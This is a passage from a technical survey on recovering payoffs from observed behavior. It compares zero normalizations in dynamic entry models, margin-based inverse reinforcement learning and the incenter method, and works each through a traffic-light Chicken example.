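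Choosing the wrong zero for payoffs often does no harm when the goal is to predict what players would do under a new policy. Suppose the police impose a fine worth 0.5 on every driver who dares. The gains from yielding rise to $x = -0.5$ and $y = 2.5$, and the independent-play prediction rises from 2/3 to 5/6 in every version of the payoffs in the table. If the police instead take 10% of whatever a driver gets from daring, the choice of zero matters, because it changes how much 10% of a payoff is. In the true game, the payoff from daring against a driver who yields falls from 7 to 6.3 and the prediction becomes 0.87, but in all three normalized versions the prediction stays at 2/3.

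*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which predictions are unaffected by setting one action's payoff to zero when there is a single decision maker. In a one-shot model, a prediction is unaffected if it depends on payoffs only through the differences between actions. Setting a payoff to zero therefore doesn't affect predictions about adding known amounts to the payoffs or removing an action. It does affect predictions about changing different actions' payoffs by different percentages, or about introducing a new action, unless the new action's payoff is a weighted average of existing ones.

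### Entry costs, fixed costs and exit values

Most entry models follow firms over several periods, which makes setting one action's payoff to zero a stronger assumption. Suppose a firm receives 10 this year if it was active last year, whatever it does now. The payment is trivial within this year, because no current action changes it, but it gave the firm a reason to enter last year.

Write $\pi_{\text{out}}$ for the list of payoffs from staying out, one for each state the firm can be in, and $\pi_{\text{in}}$ for the payoffs from being active. Given the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks, Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the data impose only

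$$\pi_{\text{in}} = A\,\pi_{\text{out}} + b,$$

where the analyst can calculate the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ from observed choices and the way states change. In a one-shot model $A$ is the identity matrix, so any error in $\pi_{\text{out}}$ carries over unchanged to $\pi_{\text{in}}$ and the difference between them is right. When today's action affects tomorrow's state, $A$ mixes the states together, and an error in one payoff distorts the others by different amounts.

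Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, examine this distortion using the cost of entering, the fixed cost of staying active, and the scrap value a firm recovers when it leaves. Even with good data on sales and prices, researchers can infer from entry and exit decisions only the entry cost minus the scrap value and one other combination that includes the fixed cost. Observing several competing firms doesn't help separate the three. Most researchers therefore set the scrap value to zero, as Suzuki does in a study of hotels in Texas, while others set the fixed cost to zero.

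In a simulation from the 2021 paper by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, the estimated entry cost depends heavily on which payoff the analyst sets to zero. The firm's true entry cost is 9, its fixed cost is 5.5 per period, its scrap value is 10, and it discounts next period's money by a factor of 0.95. If the analyst sets the scrap value to zero, the estimated entry cost falls by 9.5, the present value of collecting 10 next period. The estimate is then 9 − 9.5 = −0.5, as if the firm were paid to enter. If the analyst sets the fixed cost to zero instead, the estimate rises by the present value of all fixed costs from next period onwards. That is 0.95 × 5.5/0.05 = 104.5, which brings the estimate to 113.5. Both versions reproduce the firm's observed behavior perfectly.

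Now a government wants to encourage entry. The table shows the results for an inactive firm when demand is low.

| | True model | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entry without a subsidy | 72.99% | 72.99% | 72.99% |
| Chance of entry with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.33% | 80.33% | 80.33% |
| Chance of entry with a 10% subsidy | 80.33% | 72.53% | 99.81% |
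| Change in the firm's value from the 10% subsidy | 5.539 | −0.295 | 89.756 |

A subsidy of 0.9 has the same effect in all three models. In the true model, where the entry cost is 9, a subsidy of 10% of the entry cost is also 0.9. With the scrap value set to zero, the 10% subsidy becomes a tax of 0.05, and the model predicts less entry. With the fixed cost set to zero, it becomes a subsidy of 11.35, large enough to make the firm enter and leave repeatedly to collect it.

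Predictions can also be wrong when a policy changes how states evolve. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki simulate stores that must own land, then change the land price process so that the average price is 10% lower. At any given land price, the true probability of entry falls, because firms expect land to get cheaper and wait. A model estimated with the scrap value set to zero predicts that this probability rises, because its estimated fixed cost includes the effect of land prices. Averaged over all land prices, the model predicts a 15.1% probability of entry, compared with a true probability of 10.4%.

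These are simulations with parameters the researchers chose. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also examine real decisions, those of United States farmland owners who choose each year whether to plant crops. A standard version of the model sets the cost of not planting to zero. The researchers instead estimate that cost from land resale prices and reject the assumption that it is zero, finding that taking a field out of crops costs about $2,380 an acre on average. Both versions predict the same response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predict responses in opposite directions to a fertilizer tax. The test assumes that the price of a field equals its value to the owner, which is easier to defend than a zero chosen for convenience.

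### When the rival responds

All the dynamic results so far hold other firms' behavior fixed. In a game, a subsidy or tax changes what rivals do, so each firm faces a change in how its market develops. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017), in *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games*, show that counterfactual behavior may then be unidentified even when the policy only adds a known amount to a payoff, which is harmless when rivals' behavior is fixed.

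Their example has two firms that decide each period whether to be active. In the true model, a monopolist earns 1.2 and each of two competitors loses 1.2. An alternative model, which fits the same behavior, sets every payoff to zero except when both firms are active. When neither firm was active in the previous period, each enters with probability 0.576. The researchers then raise the cost of entry by 0.25. If the rival's strategy stays the same, both models predict that this probability falls to 0.527. Once both firms adjust, it rises to 0.634 in the true model and falls to 0.516 in the alternative.

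The rise comes from the value of being a monopolist. A higher entry cost protects a firm that is already alone in the market, because it lowers a rival's chance of entering from 0.305 to 0.207. This protection makes it worth paying more to enter first. In the alternative model, a monopolist earns nothing, so it has no profit to protect.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues conjecture from this that entry and exit data cannot determine any practically relevant prediction about a dynamic game. One example cannot establish that, and the mistake in theirs is large, since few economists would accept a model in which monopoly is worthless. They report no figures for milder mistakes, such as a scrap value that is slightly too low. But the mechanism does not depend on the size of the mistake, and an analyst who has set a payoff to zero for lack of data cannot know how large the mistake is.

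One alternative is to accept a range of answers instead of a single one. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki suggest assuming only that costs and scrap values are not negative, which implies that the entry cost is at least as large as the part a firm cannot recover. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) develop this approach for single decision makers in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They calculate upper and lower bounds on quantities such as average welfare, and let the analyst add mild restrictions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range.

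## Requiring strict preference for the observed play: Ng and Russell's linear program applied to games

A normalization fixes the zero or the unit of a payoff table but doesn't require any player to prefer the action it chose. A more direct way to exclude trivial payoffs is to require the observed action to beat each alternative by some margin. The idea comes from work on single agents, where it usually excludes the zero reward. In games, the result depends heavily on how the analyst combines the margins, and the method fails when players randomize independently.

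### The program for a single agent

In inverse reinforcement learning, an analyst observes one agent's policy, the action it takes in each state, and looks for a reward for each state that would explain that policy. Ng and Russell (2000) noted in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero in every state makes every policy optimal. They therefore choose the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from the others.

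Let $R(s)$ be the reward in state $s$ and $\pi(s)$ the action the agent takes there. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward, with later rewards discounted, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the observed policy afterwards. The program is

$$\max_R \; \sum_s \Big[ Q(s,\pi(s)) - \max_{a \ne \pi(s)} Q(s,a) \Big] \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad Q(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q(s,a) \ \text{ for all } s, a, \qquad |R(s)| \le R_{\max}.$$

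The bracket is the margin of the observed action over the next best one, and the program adds up these margins over all states. The inequalities keep the observed policy optimal. Doubling every reward doubles every margin, so without the bound $R_{\max}$ the sum could grow without limit. The last term in the objective is an L1 penalty, which subtracts $\lambda$ times the absolute value of each reward and so favours rewards that are zero in most states. Since the policy is fixed, each $Q$ is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, and an ordinary linear programming solver can solve the program.

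The zero reward scores zero, so the program does not choose it if some other reward has margins that add up to more than that reward's penalty. If the penalty weight $\lambda$ is too high, no such reward exists. Suppose a person goes either to the park or home every morning, wherever they were the day before, and always chooses the park. With a discount factor of 0.9, the margin in each of the two states is $0.9\,(R_{\text{park}} - R_{\text{home}})$, so the margins add up to $1.8\,(R_{\text{park}} - R_{\text{home}})$. If the bound is 1 and $\lambda$ is below 1.8, the program returns 1 for the park and −1 for home. If $\lambda$ is above 1.8, it returns zero for both.

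### A fixed margin

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, turn the problem around. Instead of bounding the payoffs and maximizing the margin, they fix the margin and look for the smallest payoffs that achieve it. They wanted a mobile robot to plan routes as a human teacher would. Each route $r$ has a list of features $f(r)$, such as how much of it crosses grass, and the robot scores the route by a weighted sum $w \cdot f(r)$. If $r^*$ is the teacher's route, the basic version is

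$$\min_w \; \tfrac12 \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \cdot f(r^*) \ge w \cdot f(r) + L(r) \ \text{ for every route } r.$$

The loss $L(r)$ measures how far a route departs from the teacher's, for instance by counting the places it visits that the teacher's route does not. The teacher's route must therefore beat a very different route by a larger margin than it beats a similar one. With $w = 0$ the constraint becomes $0 \ge L(r)$, which is false for any route with a positive loss. Zero weights are therefore infeasible, and so are weights close to zero, so this rule avoids the difficulty that tiny non-trivial payoffs cause for other rules.

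The full method lacks this guarantee. Because teachers are inconsistent and features are incomplete, Ratliff and colleagues let the program violate constraints but penalize each violation. Zero weights become feasible again, although they violate every constraint, and whether they are optimal depends on the data and the size of the penalty.

In one experiment by Ratliff and colleagues, a single example route that kept to a road taught the planner to follow roads in another part of the map, and a single route through trees taught it to stay hidden. The researchers aim only to copy the teacher's behavior and take no position on whether the teacher has a reward function. A margin is sensible for that purpose because it makes the copied behavior less sensitive to small errors in the weights. An analyst who reads the weights as the teacher's preferences must also assume that the teacher strongly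 prefers the chosen routes, which optimal behavior alone doesn't imply.

### From one agent to several

Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the program to traffic signals at four intersections. They solve for each agent's rewards minus that agent's average reward, so a vector of zeros represents every constant reward. They point out that this trivial solution always fits and makes all policies equally good. Like Ng and Russell, they maximize the gap between the best and second-best actions, summed over states, while bounding the rewards and penalizing their size.

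Natarajan and colleagues' agents are not in equilibrium, because a central controller chooses the joint action that maximizes a weighted sum of their rewards. Each signal has 81 possible states, and the four signals together have about 40 million, so they solve a separate program for each signal. The learned policy approached the expert's as the training set grew to about 8,000 examples, then moved away from it, which they attribute to the learner improving on the expert. But the program's constraints make the expert's policy optimal for the recovered rewards, so the learner cannot have improved on the expert under those rewards.

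A controller of this kind could not have produced the Chicken data from Aumann's payoffs. The drivers' total payoff is highest when both yield, so a controller maximizing it would tell both to yield every time. Giving one driver more weight doesn't explain the data either, because no pair of positive weights makes all three observed combinations equally good. An analyst who assumed a controller would therefore have to reject the true payoffs.

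*Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Non-Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the players' policies are known and form a Nash equilibrium. It shows that the analyst can then find each player's reward separately, with almost the same formulas as for a single agent. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) notes that the method applies to games in which a player's rewards do not depend on the others' actions. This restriction can be reasonable when play continues over many states, because the others still influence which state comes next. In a one-shot game, it removes the strategic interaction. For the Chicken example, it would mean $x = y$, and the two equilibrium conditions would then leave only $x = y = 0$.

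For correlated equilibrium, Lin and colleagues drop margins. Their linear program keeps the equilibrium inequalities and looks for large-scale payoffs that make the players' total under the observed play nearly as high as under full cooperation. In the Chicken example, full cooperation under Aumann's payoffs earns 12 and the traffic light earns 10. An analyst can close this gap without changing any incentive by subtracting 6 from each driver's payoff when the other yields and 3 when the other dares. The payoffs become 0, −1, 1 and −3, and all three observed combinations total zero. A table with the same payoff in every cell also closes the gap, however large that payoff is, so whether the program excludes trivial payoffs depends on how it measures scale.

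### Margins in the Chicken example

In a correlated equilibrium, a recommendation takes the place of a state, since the driver sees a signal and then chooses. The conditional margin is the driver's average gain from obeying a given signal, which is $(x+y)/2$ for Yield and $-x$ for Dare. The signals occur with probability 2/3 and 1/3, so multiplying each margin by the probability of its signal gives the weighted margins $(x+y)/3$ and $-x/3$. These are the differences between the two sides of the original equilibrium inequalities. In the calculations below, every payoff is bounded between −1 and 1.

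Adding the two weighted margins gives $y/3$. The gain $x$ has cancelled out, so the sum doesn't reward the analyst for explaining why anyone dares. With an L1 penalty the program becomes

$$\max \; \tfrac13 (b - d) - \lambda\,(|a| + |b| + |c| + |d|).$$

For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1/3, the solution is $b = 1$, $d = -1$ and $a = c = 0$. These payoffs are degenerate, with $x = 0$ and $y = 2$, so yielding is never worse than daring and the independent-play prediction is 1. Without the penalty, every table with $b = 1$, $d = -1$ and $a \le c$ is equally optimal, including one with the true ratio of $x$ to $y$. The penalty selects a degenerate table because setting $a$ and $c$ to zero reduces the penalty without worsening the rest of the objective.

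Ng and Russell's sum counts each state once, however often the agent visits it. The equivalent here adds the conditional margins, which gives $(y - x)/2$. For $\lambda$ below 1/2, the solution is now −1, 1, 1 and −1, so $x = -2$ and $y = 2$. This solution is also degenerate, but it lies on the opposite edge of the consistent set. A driver who sees the signal for Yield is indifferent, and the independent-play prediction is 1/2. Two reasonable ways of adding the same margins therefore give opposite ends of the range that the data allow.

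In both sums, a large margin after one signal can make up for no margin after the other. Maximizing the smallest margin prevents this. With weighted margins, the smallest margin is largest when the two are equal, so that $x + y = -x$, and $y$ is at its limit of 2. This gives $x = -1$ and $y = 2$, the incentives in Aumann's table. With conditional margins, equality means $(x+y)/2 = -x$, so $y = -3x$. Again $y = 2$, so $x = -2/3$.

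| Rule, with payoffs between −1 and 1 | Example of $a, b, c, d$ | $x$ | $y$ | Independent-play prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of weighted margins, L1 penalty | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Largest sum of conditional margins, L1 penalty | −1, 1, 1, −1 | −2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Largest smallest weighted margin | −1/2, 1, 1/2, −1 | −1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Largest smallest conditional margin | −1/3, 1, 1/3, −1 | −2/3 | 2 | 3/4 |
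| True payoffs | 6, 2, 7, 0 | −1 | 2 | 2/3 |

Weighted margins give the correct prediction in the table only by luck. Making the two weighted margins equal means that $\tfrac23 x + \tfrac13 y = 0$, so a driver would be indifferent against an opponent who ignores the light and yields two thirds of the time. The rule therefore predicts that drivers will yield exactly as often after the light breaks as before. This holds for Aumann's payoffs, but if $b$ were 3 instead of 2, the correct prediction would be 3/4 and the rule would still give 2/3. Conditional margins would then give the correct prediction, also by luck.

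Fixing the margin as Ratliff and colleagues do changes only the scale in this example. If each conditional margin must be at least 1 and the analyst minimizes the sum of the squared payoffs, the result is $x = -1$ and $y = 3$, with the same prediction of 3/4. Requiring weighted margins of at least 1 gives $x = -3$ and $y = 6$, and a prediction of 2/3. So the choice that matters is the unit in which to measure a margin. (Measuring it as a distance from the edges of the consistent set gives another answer again, the incenter.)

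In all four solutions $y$ is 2, the largest value the bound allows, because the data do not limit how bad a crash could be.

### Play that leaves no margin

If there is no traffic light and each driver independently yields with probability 2/3, the gain from yielding is $(2x+y)/3$ whichever action the driver takes. In equilibrium this gain must be zero, so every consistent table has $y = -2x$, as before, and a margin of zero after both actions.

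This defeats every version of the rule. The summed margins are zero for all consistent payoffs, so the L1 penalty alone determines the solution, which is the zero table. Without the penalty, all consistent tables tie, including the zero table. A fixed margin of 1 is impossible, because the same number would have to be at least 1 and at most −1. If the analyst allows violations and penalizes them equally for both actions, the solution is again the zero table. If the penalty instead depends on how often the driver takes the action, yielding counts for more, and the program returns payoffs that make the driver prefer to yield whatever the other does. A driver with those payoffs would never dare, but the real one dares a third of the time.

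Reddy and colleagues' approach fails in the same way whenever a player randomizes in their Nash equilibrium. Independent play also doesn't determine the direction of the preferences, since a coordination game with $x = 1$ and $y = -2$ fits it as well as Chicken does.

With real data the margins are rarely exactly zero, which is worse because sampling error then determines which game is recovered. In 90 encounters with independent play, the expected counts are 40 in which both players yield, 20 in which only the first dares, 20 in which only the second dares, and 10 in which both dare. The table shows two samples close to these counts, each with the payoffs that maximize the smallest weighted margin.

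| Both yield | Only column dares | Only row dares | Both dare | $x$ | $y$ | Smallest margin | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 21 | 21 | 9 | −1 | 2 | 1/30 | Chicken |
| 41 | 19 | 19 | 11 | 1 | −2 | 1/30 | Coordination |

Moving one or two encounters between cells reverses the drivers' preferences, and most samples of this size differ more from the expected counts than these two do. A driver who learns that the other will yield should dare in the first game and yield in the second, but the independent-play prediction is 2/3 in both rows and so does not reveal this reversal. The margin is a better indicator. It is 1/30 here and 1/3 for the traffic-light data, with the same bound on payoffs, so an analyst who uses this rule should always report it along with the payoffs.

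Models of noisy choice avoid the problem by treating randomness as error instead of indifference. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a model can account for behavior that is not optimal under any non-trivial reward.

When players always take the same action, a margin is possible, but it constrains only some of the payoffs. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider two hunters who must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. If the analyst only sees both hunt stag, the equilibrium conditions compare each hunter's payoffs from stag and hare when the partner hunts stag. They put no limit on the payoffs when the partner hunts hare. Freihaut and Ramponi give two payoff tables that satisfy these conditions. The first number in each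 pair is the row hunter's payoff.

| | Table A: column hunts stag | Table A: column hunts hare | Table B: column hunts stag | Table B: column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Row hunts hare | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

Table B turns the hunt into a kind of Chicken, with new equilibria in which one hunter hunts stag and the other hunts hare. These equilibria require that a hunter whose partner hunts stag do at least as well by hunting hare. A positive margin for the observed play rules them out because it requires that the hunter do worse by hunting hare.

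Table A passes the margin test, since stag beats hare by 2 for each hunter. But hunting stag is now better whatever the partner does, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. A margin rule with an L1 penalty would not make it a strict equilibrium again, because the rule would set both payoffs against a hare hunter to zero, as they do not affect the margin. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that a single observed equilibrium is too little information to recover meaningful rewards, and this remains true after the analyst excludes every table with a zero margin.

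### A strict equilibrium for almost any joint play

When payoff tables are unrestricted, requiring strict preference almost never turns the inverse problem into a test of whether the players are in equilibrium. A short construction using the quadratic score, a rule for grading probability forecasts, shows why.

Take one player, and let $q_j(s)$ be the probability it assigns to the others playing $s$ after it receives the recommendation $j$. The analyst can calculate this belief from the joint play. Now set the player's payoffs to

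$$u(j,s) = 2\,q_j(s) - \sum_t q_j(t)^2 .$$

Choosing an action under these payoffs is like submitting a forecast of what the others will do. If the player has received the recommendation $j$ and takes action $k$, it expects

$$\sum_s q_j(s)\,u(k,s) \;=\; \sum_s q_j(s)^2 \;-\; \sum_s \big(q_j(s) - q_k(s)\big)^2 .$$

The last sum is the squared distance between the two beliefs. It is zero when $k = j$, so the player does best by obeying, and any other action lowers its expected payoff by exactly this amount. If every recommendation leads to a different belief, every deviation is strictly worse. Actions that the player never takes have no associated belief, but the analyst can give them a payoff of −2 in every case, which is below any possible score. Repeating this for each player makes the observed joint play a strict correlated equilibrium.

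In the Chicken example, a driver's probabilities for the other yielding and daring are 1/2 and 1/2 after the signal for Yield, and 1 and 0 after the signal for Dare. Their squares sum to 1/2 and 1, so the payoffs are

$$a = 1 - \tfrac12 = 0.5, \quad b = 1 - \tfrac12 = 0.5, \quad c = 2 - 1 = 1, \quad d = 0 - 1 = -1 .$$

This gives $x = -0.5$ and $y = 1.5$. The squared distance between the beliefs is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, which equals the gain from obeying either signal. This distance is the same in both directions, so the two conditional margins are equal. The construction therefore gives the same ratio of 1 to 3 and the same prediction of 3/4 as maximizing the smallest conditional margin.

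The payoffs look reasonable because the data are. Suppose the light malfunctions, and the drivers both yield half of the time and crash the other half. Each driver is now certain what the other will do, and the construction gives payoffs of 1, −1, −1 and 1. With these payoffs, a driver likes a crash as much as both drivers yielding, and prefers crashing to yielding when the other driver goes. The payoffs are neither trivial nor degenerate, and they have a larger margin than those for the working light.

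Independent play is the exception, because every recommendation then leads to the same belief. All the distances are zero, so the construction returns trivial payoffs. No other payoffs could give a strict preference between two actions the player uses, since the player would have to prefer each to the other while holding the same belief. But non-trivial payoffs still exist, such as those with $y = -2x$ for the drivers. An analyst who excludes only trivial payoffs will therefore never reject equilibrium in a one-shot game with unrestricted tables, as long as each player has at least two actions. An analyst who also requires strict preference will reject it only if two recommendations lead to identical beliefs, which sampling error makes unlikely even when the players choose independently.

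Waugh and colleagues warn that excluding trivial rewards may leave no reward that fits. In a one-shot game this can happen only if the analyst has also restricted the payoffs in some other way, though a mild restriction can be enough. If the analyst requires that a driver prefer yielding to crashing, then $y$ is positive, and a driver who knows that the other will dare has no reason to follow a signal to dare, so the data from the malfunctioning light are inconsistent with equilibrium.

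## Choosing the most central payoffs: the incenter method

A margin rule's answer depends on the unit in which the analyst measures the margin. One way to settle the unit is to measure geometric distance from the edges of the consistent set and choose the payoffs farthest from the nearest edge. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, call this choice the incenter and use it for single decision makers. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, extend it to games.

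Trivial and degenerate payoffs both lie on the boundary of the consistent set, so the incenter avoids both. But the payoffs it selects depend on the units of the features. They can also still be all zero when players choose actions strictly inside their allowed range, as firms that set prices usually do.

### Equilibrium as a variational inequality

Cui and colleagues study players who choose from a continuous range, such as firms setting a price. Let $\hat x_i$ be player $i$'s observed action and $g_i(\hat x)$ the slope of its payoff there, meaning how fast the payoff rises as the player increases its own action. The observed actions form a Nash equilibrium if and only if

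$$\sum_i g_i(\hat x)\,(x_i - \hat x_i) \le 0 \quad\text{for every feasible combination of actions } x.$$

A condition of this form is called a variational inequality. Players can move separately, so each term must be zero or negative on its own. A firm's payoff may have a positive slope at its price ceiling, because the firm cannot raise its price further, but the slope must be zero when the price is inside the allowed range. The equivalence holds only if each player's payoff is shaped so that a zero slope marks the best action rather than the worst.

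Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013), in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium Using Inverse Optimization*, turned this into the inverse problem of finding payoffs that satisfy the inequality for actions believed to be equilibria. Cui and colleagues object that this approach picks one of the many answers that fit, with no principle for choosing among them.

Suppose each payoff is a weighted sum of known features, and let $\vartheta$ be the list of all players' weights. Each pair of an observation and an alternative $x$ gives one linear inequality, $\vartheta \cdot h \le 0$. The vector $h$ contains, for each player, the slopes of the features multiplied by $x_i - \hat x_i$. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form a cone, as in the Chicken example.

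### The convex program

The incenter is the vector in the cone with the largest angle to the nearest part of the boundary. If the cone has an interior, the analyst can find it by solving

$$\min_\vartheta \lVert\vartheta\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \vartheta \cdot h + \lVert h\rVert \le 0 \ \text{ for every } h.$$

Dividing the constraint by $\lVert h\rVert$ shows that $\vartheta$ must lie at least one unit inside each boundary plane. The sine of the angle between $\vartheta$ and a plane is the distance from $\vartheta$ to the plane divided by the length of $\vartheta$. The shortest $\vartheta$ that satisfies the constraint therefore makes the largest possible angle with its nearest boundary plane.

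This is a fixed-margin rule in which the required margin is the length of $h$. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues point out that replacing this length with the number of places where two routes differ gives the maximum margin planning method of Ratliff and colleagues.

This is a fixed-margin rule in which the required margin is the length of $h$. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues point out that replacing this length with the number of places where two routes differ gives the maximum margin planning method of Ratliff and colleagues.

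Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues also compare the incenter with an earlier proposal, the circumcenter, which minimizes the largest angle to any consistent vector. Computing the circumcenter is NP-hard in general. In their simulations with consistent data, the incenter recovered the true costs more accurately than either the circumcenter or an arbitrary consistent vector. The runs took 98 seconds for the incenter and 1,323 seconds for the circumcenter.

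### The incenter of the Chicken example

The drivers choose between two actions and a traffic light coordinates them, so the variational inequality does not apply directly. The geometry does. In terms of the row driver's four payoffs $(a, b, c, d)$, the two equilibrium inequalities have the directions $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $(-1, 0, 1, 0)$, with lengths 2 and $\sqrt2$. Requiring a distance of 1 from each edge gives

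$$\frac{x+y}{2} = 1, \qquad \frac{-x}{\sqrt2} = 1,$$

so $x = -\sqrt2$, $y = 2 + \sqrt2$ and $y/|x| = 1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$. The independent-play prediction is 0.71, compared with the true 2/3. Each inequality is divided by its own length, so it makes no difference how often each signal occurs.

The shortest payoff vector with these incentives is $a = -0.71$, $b = 1.71$, $c = 0.71$ and $d = -1.71$. A driver's two payoffs sum to zero against either action of the other driver ($a + c = 0$ and $b + d = 0$). Minimizing the length has removed the part of the payoffs that depends only on the other driver's action, and with it the information that part held about welfare.

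Now describe the same payoffs by two features: a reward for winning (daring while the other yields) and a penalty for a crash. If the analyst counts each crash as 1 unit, the incenter has the same ratio of 2.41. If the analyst counts each crash as 10 units, a tenth of the penalty per unit describes the same crash. The set of consistent payoffs has not changed, but in the new coordinates the wedge opens from 45 to 84 degrees, and its midline describes different drivers. In general, counting a crash as $n$ units gives

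$$\frac{y}{|x|} = 1 + \sqrt{1 + n^2}.$$

| Units recorded per crash | $y/\lvert x\rvert$ | Independent-play prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 11.05 | 0.92 |
| True payoffs | 2 | 0.67 |

An analyst can obtain any prediction between 2/3 and 1 by choosing the unit. The true ratio happens to be the limit for very small units. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues also offer a version that fits an elliptical rather than a circular cone inside the consistent set, but with two features it picks the same midline, so its prediction also depends on the unit.

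The units also matter for the main argument for the incenter, that it is the choice most robust to disturbances in the data. If a driver's prediction is $q$, the signal for Yield is worth obeying as long as the other driver yields in at most a share $q$ of the encounters in which this driver yields. The signal for Dare is worth obeying as long as at most a share $1-q$ of this driver's dares end in a crash. In the data these shares are 1/2 and 0. The first incenter leaves room for them to rise by 0.21 and 0.29, and the version with 10 units per crash leaves 0.42 and 0.08. An analyst who cared equally about errors in the two shares would choose $q = 3/4$, which leaves 0.25 for each. Maximizing the smallest conditional margin gives the same $q$. In the sample of ten encounters that the true payoffs narrowly failed, the share for Yield was 5/7, or 0.714, so the first incenter would narrowly fail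 too.

### A loss function for large action sets

When a player can choose any price in a range, each price adds a constraint, and the program has infinitely many. Imperfect play causes another difficulty, since there may be no payoffs that satisfy all the constraints. Cui and colleagues therefore replace the constraints with a penalty. For each observation, the loss is the largest violation over all alternatives,

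$$\ell(\vartheta) = \max_x \big\{\vartheta \cdot h + \lVert h\rVert\big\},$$

and the analyst minimizes the average loss plus $\alpha R(\vartheta)$, where $R$ measures the size of $\vartheta$ and $\alpha$ is a weight. Their algorithm finds the worst alternative for each observation, adjusts $\vartheta$ to reduce the violation, and repeats. It never has to list all the alternatives.

As in maximum margin planning, the penalties make the zero vector feasible again. Its loss is the length of the longest $h$. If some payoffs satisfy all the original constraints, their loss is zero, and they beat the zero vector as long as $\alpha$ is small. There is no such guarantee when no payoffs satisfy all the constraints.

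### The return of zero when actions lie inside their range

If a firm's observed price lies strictly between its lowest and highest allowed price, the firm could move up or down. The data therefore impose both $\vartheta \cdot h \le 0$ and $-\vartheta \cdot h \le 0$, so $\vartheta \cdot h = 0$. This equation confines $\vartheta$ to a plane, so the consistent cone has no interior. The convex program then has no solution, because it would require $\vartheta \cdot h$ to be both at most $-\lVert h\rVert$ and at least $\lVert h\rVert$. The same problem arises for a driver who randomizes independently, because neither the driver nor the firm has a strict preference to measure.

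If the range is also symmetric around the observed actions, the loss function selects zero. For every feasible deviation the opposite one is feasible too, and reversing a deviation turns $h$ into $-h$. Let $h^*$ be the longest of these vectors. Then for any $\vartheta$,

$$\ell(\vartheta) \;\ge\; \max(\vartheta \cdot h^*,\, -\vartheta \cdot h^*) + \lVert h^*\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert h^*\rVert \;=\; \ell(0).$$

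Setting all payoffs to zero minimizes the loss on each observation, and therefore the average loss. If the objective also includes a norm $R$ with a positive weight, zero is the only minimizer, and the true payoffs score worse because they have the same loss but a larger norm.

For example, suppose a firm's profit at price $x$ is $\theta_1 x - \theta_2 x^2/2$ and both true weights are 1, so the firm charges 1. If it could have charged any price from 0 to 2, the loss is $|\theta_1 - \theta_2| + \sqrt2$. The loss is smallest whenever the two weights are equal, and the size penalty then selects zero for both. Setting both weights to −1 also minimizes the loss, although it makes 1 the firm's least profitable price.

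A lopsided range of prices gives non-zero weights, but they can be wrong. If the firm could have charged anything from 0 to 4, the loss is smallest at $\theta_1 - \theta_2 = -\sqrt2/2$. With a small penalty on the Euclidean norm, the weights become about −0.35 and 0.35, and a firm with that profit function would charge nothing. The term $\lVert h\rVert$ requires larger margins against more distant prices. Since most of the distant prices are higher, the loss is lower for payoffs that make high prices unattractive.

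In their price-competition model, Cui and colleagues add a normalization. Firm $i$ earns

$$U_i = x_i\,(\theta_{i1}x_1 + \theta_{i2}x_2 + \theta_{i3}s + \theta_{i4}),$$

where the bracket is the demand for its product and $s$ is an observed condition such as the state of the economy. They set $\theta_{12} = \theta_{21} = 1$, so that a rival's price increase of 1 raises a firm's demand by 1. This excludes every trivial payoff, because the effect of a firm's own price on its revenue now always depends on its rival's price. They also require $\theta_{11}$ and $\theta_{22}$ to be zero or negative, which excludes the reversed payoffs. So in this model the normalization is what rules out zero, and the incenter only chooses among the payoffs that remain.

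### Experiments on prices, quantities and traffic

Cui and colleagues test two versions of their method on simulated data. One uses only the loss function, and the other adds prior knowledge, such as the restrictions above. They compare both versions with the method of Bertsimas and colleagues, an arbitrary consistent vector, and a random vector. For price competition and for a second game, in which three firms choose how much of the same product to supply, they generate 50 sets of true parameters, each with 500 equilibria for training and 500 for testing.

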